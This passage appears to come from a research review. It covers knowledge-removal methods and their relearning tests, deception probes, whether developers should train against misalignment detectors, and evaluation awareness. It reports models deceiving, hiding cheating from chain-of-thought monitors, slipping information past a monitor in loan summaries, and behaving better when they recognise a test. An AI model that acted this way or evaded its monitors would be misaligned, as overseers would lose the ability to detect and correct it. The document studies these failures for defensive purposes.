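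Filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. *Circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its representations of dangerous text, largely prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination held up when testers both retrained the model and supplied the relevant passages.

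Filtering also works less well for tendencies than for facts. Models trained without toxic text can still produce it, and are sometimes easier to prompt into doing so than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency like rudeness or compliance from almost any text. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

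### Confining the knowledge to removable parts

If a filter misses a dangerous document, that document trains the whole model, and if it removes a harmless one, the model can't learn from it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights it can change. The developer can then delete those weights.

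Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed an improved version. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology:

1. When the model trains on an article labelled as biology, it computes its predictions as usual, but the update changes only the reserved weights.
2. When it trains on text that is reliably labelled as something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to do without them.
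3. When it trains on everything else, all weights are active and all can change.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Unlabelled biology text could still affect the rest of the model through the third step, but it has little effect there. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, they respond most strongly to further biology text, so they also store most of what the model learns from text the labels missed. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to be removed. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it. If they had filtered the data instead and missed the same text, the model would have learned from all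 144 million tokens.

They then retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles, and counted how many biology tokens each needed to match a model that had trained on everything. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well needed 92 million. The model trained with gradient routing also needed 92 million, but it would need about 5% to 6% more computation to match an ordinary model on general knowledge. Part of its resistance to relearning may come from being a slightly worse model. In the later stages of retraining, it relearned biology at about the same pace as a filtered model whose training had stopped early enough to make it equally weak on other topics.

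*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small separate module to a language model for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can switch each module on for vetted users and off for everyone else. Filtering the training data instead would require a separate model for each combination of permitted subjects. Serving five combinations with modules took a fifth of the training computation that filtering would need. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject.

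The module method did better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. In that case, the filtered model could predict text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. The modular models also resisted relearning about as well as filtered ones, but Roland and colleagues retrained them on only about half a million tokens per subject. They expect that far more retraining would bring back some of the knowledge even in filtered models.

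### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

*Distillation* trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. Developers use it to make models smaller and cheaper to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that it can also keep knowledge hidden in the teacher from passing to the student.

The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted knowledge. They also trained an *oracle*, a model of the same design that saw only English. Then they trained two student models to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

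Both students behaved almost exactly like the oracle, so an auditor who compared only their outputs could not have told them apart. But when Lee and colleagues retrained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights relearned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the oracle. Even perfect imitation of a model that never had the knowledge is therefore not enough to remove it.

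Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge have no oracle, so they need an unlearned model as the teacher. The method has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the trained model.
2. Copy the result and damage the copy by replacing its weights θ with (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise and β sets its strength.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs on ordinary, unlabelled text.

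At α = 0, the weights don't change and keep any hidden knowledge. A larger α destroys more of what the weights contain, so the copy takes more computation to repair but relearns the unwanted knowledge more slowly. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining and required labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

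The student learns whatever remains in the teacher's outputs, so distillation cannot make up for poor unlearning. In an arithmetic experiment, distillation helped less when the teacher still solved 7% of the unwanted problems than when it solved 1%.

The results were also less impressive on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues used the method on Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, to remove the knowledge that WMDP tests. The model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.9% lower, and other methods balanced durability and general ability about as well. They suspect that the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. A developer with more computation might do better, but nobody has yet shown this at the size of a commercial model.

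### A comparison on models from 2026

Filtering and gradient routing require pretraining from scratch, so they cannot be applied to an existing model. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed REX, a method for moving knowledge into removable parts after pretraining. It applies to *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts.

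1. Add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing ones that hazardous text uses much more than ordinary text does.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text only the old ones, while the router learns to send each kind to the right place.
3. Delete the new experts, and apply a light version of RMU to what is left.

They compared REX with nine unlearning methods on three recent models. To see how long the removal lasted, they fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, after removing the life-science material. This is much milder than an attempt to restore the knowledge, and closer to what developers routinely do. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after fine-tuning, for REX and two of the nine methods:

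| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% → 82.2% | 66.9% → 83.0% | 28.6% → 77.4% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX, experts attached during fine-tuning | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |

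A low score just after unlearning is a poor predictor of the score after fine-tuning. On Gemma 4, gradient difference and RMU scored below REX just after unlearning but far above it after fine-tuning.

REX's best results require the developer to reattach the deleted experts, fine-tune the whole model and delete them again. Jin and colleagues argue that the experts absorb the updates that would otherwise restore the knowledge during this fine-tuning. People who download the public model do not have the experts, so the last row is a better guide to what happens when users fine-tune it themselves. In that row, REX still did 5 to 13 points better than each of the nine methods that had left the model usable.

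Much of the knowledge evidently stays in the old experts and the other shared weights. On Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts without the final RMU step left accuracy at 62.9%. The RMU step lowered it to 32.4%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 63.0%. Intern-S2 was similar, at 64.3% after the deletion alone and 64.6% after fine-tuning. On these two models, fine-tuning seems to have completely undone the RMU step, leaving only the effect of the deletion. Gemma 4 ended well below its score after the deletion alone, so some of the effect of RMU survived on that model.

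REX also removed more harmless knowledge than RMU. It lowered the MMLU score of Qwen3.5 from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, more than half of the MMLU loss was in ten biology and health subjects, which make up only 15% of the questions. The comparison did not include filtering or distillation, so it does not show how REX ranks against them.

### What a passed relearning test leaves open

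As with other audits, a relearning test that finds nothing may have been too weak. The studies of filtering and removable modules differ about 600-fold in how much text they retrained on, so "resists relearning" means something different in each. The result also depends on the training settings. Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to make fine-tuning harder, and after a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as the original model had.

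The researchers also tried to defeat their own test. They trained a model to hide the birthdays of certain invented people while still giving those of others, so that it could not simply suppress the whole topic. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. But they warn that the test might fail if a model hid each fact in a different part of its weights, because restoring some facts would then not restore the rest. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it cannot be used for skills such as programming.

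Different tests can produce opposite results for the same method. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, gives a model a multiple-choice question and uses its representations to identify which answer it recognises as correct. When models were told to conceal an answer they knew, the test identified it 70% to 87% of the time. After RMU, the test did no better than on questions the model had never been able to answer. Dingeto counts this as erasure, meaning that no prompt brings the knowledge back, but accepts that fine-tuning might.

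RMU disrupts a model's representations, so a test that reads those representations is likely to find nothing even if the facts remain in the weights. The relearning results suggest that most of the facts do remain. A developer who relied only on the recognition test would conclude that the knowledge was gone and could release a model that regains it during ordinary fine-tuning.

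## Training against a deception detector or keeping it for the final check

A tendency to deceive is even harder to locate than a piece of knowledge. It doesn't come from a particular set of documents, and a successful lie looks like an honest answer. Many researchers therefore look inside the model, using probes trained to distinguish its lies from its honest responses.

A developer with a deception detector can penalise whatever it flags during training, in the hope of removing the deception, or keep it out of training and use it only to accept or reject finished models.

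### How a deception probe works

Most deception probes are small linear classifiers. The developer collects examples labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model on each one, and records its representation h at a chosen layer and token. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

close to 1 on the deceptive examples and close to 0 on the honest ones. The probe flags any response that scores above a threshold.

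The probe's *sensitivity* is the share of lies it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of honest responses it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Suppose the sensitivity is 95%, the false-positive rate is 1%, and a chatbot lies once in 1,000 responses. In a million responses, the probe flags 950 of the 1,000 lies but also 9,990 honest responses, so fewer than one flag in eleven is a lie. Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 50%.

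Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported that probes could predict when models with an implanted trigger would misbehave, with AUROCs above 99%. The probes needed only generic training examples, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered once "yes" and once "no".

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, which they believe is the largest of its kind, and trained probes on 152,980 of them. Nearly all the lies contradict a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the conversation, so the labels do not depend on what a particular model believes. To score a response, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for a "yes" reply and a "no" reply.

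The probes were tested on AI agents, some of which were instructed to pursue a hidden side task. On one benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. Probes also use much less computation than such monitors, and they can detect lies that are undetectable from the text alone. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, and only one was lying. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 99.5%.

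### How far to trust the scores

Lies that a model learns in training can be harder to detect than lies that a prompt asks for. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to have a hidden trait, such as fabricating citations about AI safety, and to deny it when asked. They counted a denial as a lie only if the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the trait. They tested two probes and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions. The detectors' median balanced accuracies at distinguishing lies from honest answers were 81% to 85% for models that a prompt had told to lie, but only 50% to 65% for the trained liars.

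The threshold accounts for part of this drop. On the trained liars, one probe had an AUROC of 75% but a balanced accuracy of only 52%. It still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold on ordinary text, and that threshold no longer separated the two. They also reran an influential earlier study that had reported a sensitivity of at least 96%. After they corrected an error in how its code set the threshold, the sensitivity was 73%.

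Hollinsworth and colleagues did better on seven models of this kind and one of their own. Their probes had AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. But they got about the same median result without a probe, by comparing how likely the model was to admit the lie with how likely it was to deny it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found another limit of the probe in a model they built themselves, which promoted a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and behaved normally with free users. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free user. If so, those denials aren't lies, and an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would learn nothing about the goal.

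Every accuracy figure also depends on someone having labelled the lies correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give three reasons why this is hard:

- A model may mislead people by reflex, much as an opossum plays dead, without any plan to make them believe something false.
- A model that lies because a prompt gives it a deceptive character may only be playing a role.
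- A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, so that its false answer is sincere.

One of their examples is a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to convey applicants' nationalities without triggering the monitor. It could have planned this concealment or just acquired a habit of writing differently about different applicants. A detector of strategic deception should flag only planned concealment, and researchers would need further experiments to tell which had happened.

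Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability of at least 95%". They think a weaker signal could still be useful alongside other audits.

### Rejecting a model or penalising it

In 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that using a misalignment detector to validate models is very different from training against it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 overview of the debate, summarises MacDermott's example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an *aligned* model, meaning one that pursues the goals the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. But a small change in weights could turn any misaligned model that fails the test into a misaligned model that passes.

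Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, tests each finished model and discards the ones that fail. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. Because 18% of models pass, the developer needs 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6 attempts on average to get one that passes.

Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. The optimiser can avoid the penalty by making a small change to each failing model that leaves it misaligned. Every model then passes, but only 10% are aligned.

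If developers use the test only to reject trained models, its error rates still apply because training produced those models without it. Using the test as a training penalty lets it influence every update. Studying each failure before choosing the next idea falls between these two uses, as with any test that developers use repeatedly.

The second result is a worst case, because a penalty might make some models honest. Suppose it makes every model pass and truly corrects a share h of the misaligned models that would have failed. Those models are 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the total, so the share of aligned models becomes

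0.1 + 0.81h.

This is 10% if the penalty corrects nothing and 91% if it corrects every model that would have failed the test. It exceeds the 50% from rejection when h is above 0.4/0.81 ≈ 0.49, so the penalty must correct about half of the models that the test would have caught, assuming it doesn't harm the aligned ones.

Training runs are expensive, which favours the penalty. With a budget of five runs, there is a 37% chance that every model fails the test. A developer who can afford only one run, and will release the model regardless of the test result, does better with a penalty whenever h is above zero.

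However, a penalty can also increase the amount of misalignment that nobody can see. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* divides models into aligned ones, *weak schemers* that the monitor detects and *strong schemers* that it misses. Let their shares before the penalty be a, w and s. Suppose the penalty eliminates the weak schemers and multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers by R. The new share of strong schemers is

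s / (s + R·a),

which is no larger than s only if R is at least 1 + w/a. In MacDermott's example, a = 0.10, w = 0.81 and s = 0.09, so R has to be at least 9.1. The penalty would have to correct every model that the test would have caught.

The two criteria can lead to opposite choices. At h = 0.6, the penalty produces an aligned model 59% of the time, more often than rejection does. But the other 41% of runs produce a misaligned model that the test misses, compared with 9% without the penalty. The formula also implies that the more weak schemers a developer finds across its training runs, the more cautious it should be about training against the monitor.

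### Adding a second detector

Adding a second good detector can make the final check much more reliable. Suppose the developer in MacDermott's example adds a test with the same error rates as the first, and the two tests' mistakes are independent. Of 100 models, 8.1 are aligned and pass both tests, while 0.9 are misaligned and pass both. A model that passes both is aligned with probability 8.1/9 = 90%, but the developer now needs about 11 attempts on average to get such a model.

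If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability that the model is aligned stays at 50%. In an intermediate case, where 90% of the aligned models and half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, it rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. Two probes trained on the same lies and the same layer are likely to share many mistakes, so a developer can't multiply their error rates to get the chance that both are wrong.

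### Objections to relying on rejection

Rejecting models that fail the test achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this, and made the argument for rejection in reply to the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only pause development or train against the detector.

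Under these conditions, training does better than the final check even if it rarely succeeds. If all aligned models and half of the misaligned ones pass, the penalty produces an aligned model with probability 0.01 + 0.495h, which exceeds 2% once h is above 0.02. But even at h = 0.1 the probability is only 6%, so neither method would justify releasing the model.

Training ideas may also fail together, because they come from the same research community and use similar methods. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case 20% of ideas work, and a 50% chance that no ideas work. On average, 10% of ideas still work, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes now gets an aligned one only 35% of the time. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first nine fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has a 21% chance, because nine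 failures are evidence that none of the ideas work.

Another objection is that every training run already involves tests of alignment. Developers reward answers that look good to human raters or to another model, and these ratings, like a detector's score, are imperfect signs of alignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, making this point. If he is right, developers have to decide which signals to train on and which to reserve for testing.

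A signal can also do more good in training than in a test. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is aligned after passing a test are the odds before the test multiplied by how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. Training on the signal can raise the odds before the test while making the test less informative. In MacDermott's example, if training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would still do better than the 50% achieved by using the test to reject models. The argument therefore depends on how often a penalty makes models honest, which only experiments can show.

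### An experiment with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a detector influences training. Developers train chatbots on the preferences of people who compare two responses, and a rater who can't spot a lie may prefer it to an honest but less satisfying answer. Careful raters can catch the lie, but they are expensive. In a talk about the work, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy estimated that examining one long transcript from a coding agent could cost thousands of dollars. A detector could save money by sending only suspicious responses to the careful raters.

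DolusChat is a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one conversation, the instructions to an app's assistant include a log entry about the app showing unsuitable content to children. A company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it. A response counted as deceptive only if the conversation directly contradicted it.

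The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on 5% of the conversations, using the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 99.3%.
2. Use the probe to label the rest. A simulated rater valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1.
3. Turn these values into choices. The rater preferred option x to option y with probability eˣ/(eˣ + eʸ), so an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time. A detected lie beat it about 12% of the time by this formula, although the paper gives 5%.
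4. Train the model on these choices, then measure how often it lies on new conversations. Another model, GPT-4o, judged the responses and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

The detector affected the model only through the labels, but training on those labels still rewarded lies that the detector missed.

Cundy and Gleave varied the detector's threshold, and with it the sensitivity. They also compared two training algorithms. One is *on-policy*, which means that the model learns from responses it generates during training. It writes eight responses to each prompt, and a *reward model* trained on the rater's choices scores them. The other is *off-policy* and learns directly from the fixed pairs in the dataset. The table shows three of the resulting models:

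| Training | Detector sensitivity | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, deception rose abruptly once the detector's sensitivity fell below roughly 70%. More than 85% of responses were then deceptive, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of the lies. With off-policy training, deception rose gradually as sensitivity fell and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities.

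A calculation suggests why on-policy training went wrong. If the detector has sensitivity s, the average reward is 2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s for a lie and 1 for the truth. Lying indiscriminately therefore gets more reward than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. The on-policy models lied at sensitivities well above that, so they must have learned to favour lies that the detector would miss. On-policy training makes this easier because it compares the scores of several responses the model tries, whereas the off-policy algorithm uses only one fixed pair per prompt.

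The original model already lied in 22% of its responses. Many of those lies were harmless or came in conversations that pushed it to lie. Compared with that baseline, 8% is a clear improvement, but an off-policy rate just under 25% would be no improvement.

The third factor was how strongly training held the model close to a reference model. On-policy training maximised

reward − β·KL,

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The reference was a version of the same Llama model that had first learned to imitate the preferred responses, and it rarely lied. With a detector of about 70% sensitivity, around 90% of responses were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the rate approached zero as β increased. With a sensitivity of about 90%, β mattered much less. It made no significant difference to off-policy training.

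A weak detector could still produce an honest model, but only if the reference model was honest and the pull towards it was strong. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is practical for the largest models, because developers now tend to set β, the strength of that pull, very low when training models to reason.

More capable systems might also need better detectors. When Cundy and Gleave used a more accurate reward model, on-policy training kept producing deceptive models until the detector reached a higher sensitivity. But the detector also improved with model size, from an AUROC of 98.1% at 1 billion parameters to 99.5% at 70 billion. Training runs on models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend, but deception was low in all three when sensitivity was above 90%.

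To catch more than 99% of lies, the probe had to flag over 10% of truthful responses. In the main experiment, these false alarms would only waste the careful raters' time. In a cheaper version, the developer penalises everything the detector flags without human review, which would save about 48,600 expensive labels in a typical case. In early results, deception in this version was low when the detector caught 80% to 90% of lies but rose again above 90%, possibly because the false alarms gave the reward model more information about the detector.

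Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector sensitivity above 90%, off-policy training, a strong penalty for diverging from a trusted reference model, and separate monitoring that isn't used to produce the labels. The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other settings. All the results come from one synthetic dataset and a simulated rater, and the detector was trained on the same kind of lies it was later used to detect. Cundy and Gleave also started with a model that its developer had already trained to be honest.

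### Penalising the representations directly

In that experiment, the detector influenced only the labels. A developer can also put the probe's score into the loss, so that each update directly changes the representations that the probe reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared keeping the probe frozen throughout training with refitting it on labelled examples after every update to the model. In both cases, another term in the loss kept the model close to the original on ordinary prompts.

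Frozen probes failed in the way MacDermott predicted. In training meant to stop models from complying with harmful requests, the penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A possible explanation comes from *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025), which deleted linear directions one at a time and found between 20 and nearly 100 that encode deception, depending on the model. A penalty on a single fixed direction leaves the others untouched.

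Refitted probes did change behaviour. The researchers tested Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, on 100 prompts that pressured it to contradict its beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes, with no loss of general ability. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the version of each model that scored best on the honesty test.

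Dishonesty also remained detectable. Fresh linear probes trained on the finished models had AUROCs of 98% to 99%, compared with 99% for the original model. In concept erasure, it is a failure if a fresh classifier can still recover the attribute when the adversary cannot, but here recovery is desirable because an auditor needs to recognise dishonesty. However, the main results come from labelled examples like those used to train the probes, so they are weaker evidence that a probe would catch the lies these models still tell.

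Whether a probe still works after training against it also depends on the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity stayed detectable when researchers used a probe's scores to choose between pairs of responses for an off-policy algorithm. Ordinary supervised training on the probe's scores did not keep toxicity detectable in this way, and using several probes at once helped only slightly.

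Training with refitted probes probably gave better results because nothing in it rewarded dishonesty, whereas Cundy and Gleave's raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth. Kaufmann and colleagues (also described in the 2026 overview) found a similar pattern when training on a model's *chain of thought* (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it answers. Training made the reasoning less informative to a monitor when the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the answer, but not when the two were compatible. A developer might therefore estimate the risk in advance by checking whether the rest of the training rewards the behaviour the detector penalises.

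### Which detectors to hold back

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve for monitoring every tool that inspects how the model produced it. The essay discusses an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model for writing in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. OpenAI recommended against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its most capable models.

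Nanda considers a blanket ban premature because other kinds of probe may still work if one kind stops working. Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, replies that what matters is having a held-out detector. A developer that trains on a model's behaviour can still inspect the model's reasoning and representations. If the developer trains on the representations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have become honest or its representations may have become uninformative, and the developer may have nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any method that seems to work unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour.

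Whether to train against a detector depends largely on how serious the misbehaviour is. According to one reply to *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, training on what a monitor finds is reasonable for frequent failures that do little harm individually, such as deliberately poor work. A developer learns little from seeing the same failure again. A sign that a model is plotting against its developer is much rarer and more valuable as evidence, which strengthens the case for not training against the detector that found it.

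Keeping a detector out of training also takes good engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the system that rewarded them. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its own models and then checked whether it had caused harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that a measure of how much the reasoning reveals to a monitor stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, and calls this moderately strong evidence against serious harm. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure was unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4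 Thinking.

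## Unwanted goals in models that can recognise a test

Certifying that a model lacks a goal is harder than certifying that it ignores a feature such as ethnicity, because a goal isn't an input that an auditor can change. A chatbot with a hidden goal may behave exactly like one without it until acting differently would serve the goal, for example when the chatbot gets a chance to avoid further training, and that situation may never come up in a test.

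The test itself can also affect the result. A loan model treats an application the same way whether it comes from a customer or an auditor, because it receives only the application. A language model receives a conversation and can notice signs that somebody has staged it, such as a convenient opportunity to misbehave. If its behaviour varies with such signs, it has *evaluation awareness*. It may then behave better or worse elsewhere than it does in tests.

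### What behaviour alone can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, stated this problem as a theorem. A hypothesis θ describes how a model would behave in every possible conversation. It gives the probability π_θ(a | h, z) that the model takes action a after the conversation h if it observes the signal z. The signal can be anything that correlates with testing, such as the format of a prompt. The theorem has three assumptions:

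1. The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of conversations, H_E.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, give the same behaviour in H_E but different behaviour outside it.

Under these assumptions, no test confined to H_E can distinguish θ from θ′. The probability of any test conversation is the probability of the evaluator's messages times that of the model's replies. The evaluator follows the same procedure with both models, and by assumption both reply in the same way. Every possible test record is therefore equally likely under θ and θ′, so any pass/fail rule passes both equally often. Models that behave acceptably when tested can therefore all pass while having different goals.

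The third assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the proof doesn't need the second assumption. The theorem is still useful because it identifies a problem that more testing of the same kind cannot fix. If an auditor could sample conversations from real use, the usual bounds on rare failures would hold whatever goal the model had. But if every test conversation contains a sign of testing, the sample does not represent real use, and adding more such conversations would only tighten a bound on how often the model fails in tests.

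Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs, the first agent failed in 0.009% of the test layouts and the second in 0.008%, which is no detectable difference. In the deployment layouts, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

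The second agent needs no concept of a test, since it only reacts to guardrails. An agent that relied on guardrails to find its way would also pass the tests and fail once the guardrails were gone, but from incompetence rather than a different objective. The theorem covers both cases.

A language model can learn this kind of switch easily. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. It chose the right label every time on new prompts. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, only 16% of its outputs were correct, and two thirds were neither label. Because the switch depended on the wording, an auditor could have exposed it by rewording the announcements, but a model that recognised tests by their meaning would be harder to catch.

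### How much hiding the test can help

Making tests look more like real use limits how differently a model can behave in the two settings. Suppose an observer who sees everything the model sees has to guess whether a conversation is a test, when half of them are, and let q be the accuracy of the best possible observer. Any behaviour can serve as a guess, just as a lender's decisions can serve as a guess about applicants' ethnicity. The frequency of any behaviour can therefore differ between tests and real use by at most

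2q − 1.

Santos-Grueiro proves a related bound, √(2·I(Z; R)), where I(Z; R) is the information that the signal carries about whether the conversation is a test, measured with natural logarithms. If a yes-or-no signal is right 55% of the time in each setting, both bounds allow a difference of about 10 percentage points.

If a model that never misbehaved in tests could still misbehave in up to a tenth of real conversations, that limit would be reassuring for a common fault such as flattery but little help with rare disasters. To lower the limit to one in ten million, even the best possible observer would have to be right at most 50.000005% of the time when judging whether a conversation is a test. As with concept erasure, testers can't measure how well that observer would do.

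Ordinary testing is still useful despite the theorem. Any violation a test finds is real, and a passed test can bound how often the model fails in the tested setting. The theorem shows that a well-behaved model can have a hidden goal if the class of models is rich enough, but it doesn't give the probability of this. Training may produce such models often or almost never, and only other evidence can show which.

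### How models respond to signs of a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to make its tests realistic. In early April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) described scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Later that month, AISI reported that all the models in its latest tests could reliably tell the tests from real use when asked. Two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI warned that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

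In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, a model that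 mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a restriction that it would respect in real use.

A small experiment from November 2026 found a large effect in the more familiar direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested this line in a single environment and calls the results very tentative. The results are consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's findings, since the line also hints at what the test measures.

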